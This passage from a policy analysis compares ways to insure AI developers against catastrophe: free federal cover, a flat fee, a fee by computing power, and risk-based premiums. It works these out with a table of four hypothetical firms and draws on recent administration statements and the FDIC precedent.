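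The quick retreat suggests that supporting a loan guarantee for a leading developer was politically damaging in 2025. It is weaker evidence about liability cover, which would compensate victims as well as protect companies. Sacks also risked nothing by refusing, because no major developer was failing. His argument that competitors would replace a failed developer works for one badly run company, but not for a catastrophe that makes customers abandon every developer's models at once.

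### Liability in place of new rules

The Trump administration has argued that existing liability law would make AI companies more careful than new rules would. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent and Sacks, who has left his White House post, support this approach. President Trump also said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, his new AI task force told developers to report incidents immediately and repair the harm or face unspecified consequences.

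If courts enforce it, this policy should strengthen the government's position. A developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes has more reason to buy insurance, and officials who publicly rule out bailouts make a free rescue seem less likely. But Eastland reports that legal experts doubt whether existing cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough. Courts have few precedents for dividing blame between the company that develops a model and the business that uses it. Until there are more, developers may not fear liability enough to pay much for a limit on it.

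Rejecting new rules also makes it harder to charge by risk, because an insurer needs a legal right to inspect developers, and a lawsuit reveals their practices only after the damage. The prompt incident reports that the task force demands would provide only some of that information.

### Free cover, a fee by size, or a fee by risk

The table applies the possible outcomes to the four firms. For the fee based on computing power, the assumed shares of the total are 40% each for A and D and 10% each for B and C. Every method except free cover raises the full $200 million a year.

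| Firm | Free cover | Equal flat premium | Fee by computing power | Risk-based premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | $50 million | $80 million | $10 million |
| B | nothing | $50 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| C | nothing | $50 million | $20 million | $50 million |
| D | nothing | $50 million | $80 million | $120 million |
| Taxpayers | $200 million | nothing | nothing | nothing |

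All four firms would accept free cover. Their customers and lenders would probably support it too, and taxpayers would bear the expected cost of $200 million a year. Congress would agree only if it saw AI as an industry worth subsidizing or faced a sudden loss of private insurance like the one after September 11. The administration's public position makes an open subsidy unlikely for now. But even if Congress does nothing, developers who correctly expect a rescue already have some free cover, though they don't know how much.

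A flat fee would be easiest to agree on if it came with a limit on liability. Each firm would accept the deal if the limit was worth more to it than the fee, so D would be much keener than A. The developers would pay the whole cost, with A subsidizing D. Congress would have to make participation compulsory, because A might otherwise leave, and keep the fee small enough that A did not think it worth fighting. State laws already sort developers by computing power and revenue, and Congress could use the same measures.

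Which developers support risk-based premiums would depend on whether the alternative is an equal fee or one based on computing power. Both A and B would save money by switching from an equal fee to risk-based premiums. If the fee were based on computing power, only A would save by switching, but it would save $70 million a year instead of $40 million. A fee based on computing power can therefore overcharge a large, careful developer even more than an equal fee does.

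A fee based on size does have one advantage, which Trout pointed out in January 2026. Because the premium rises with activity, it discourages excessive activity even if the insurer ignores how careful each developer is. At the prices in the table, this effect is slight.

Under risk-based premiums, each firm would pay its own expected cost. A would support them if it trusted the inspectors and no longer hoped for free cover, while D would resist. B would join A against an equal fee but would have no reason to fight a fee based on computing power. To adopt risk-based premiums over D's objections, Congress would need inspectors whom the developers could neither choose nor pay directly, and some evidence about how the firms' risks compare. It would also have to make a free rescue of shareholders seem unlikely, since A might otherwise join D in opposing any charge.

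If Congress acted before a catastrophe and insisted on charging developers, an equal flat fee would probably be the easiest to pass, because it would require the least information and burden D the least. Congress could still give the insurer the power to vary the fee by risk later, starting with small differences, as the FDIC did in 1993. Congress would be wise to include that power in the original law, while D does not yet know that it is the riskiest firm. Congress took nearly sixty years to give the FDIC the same power.
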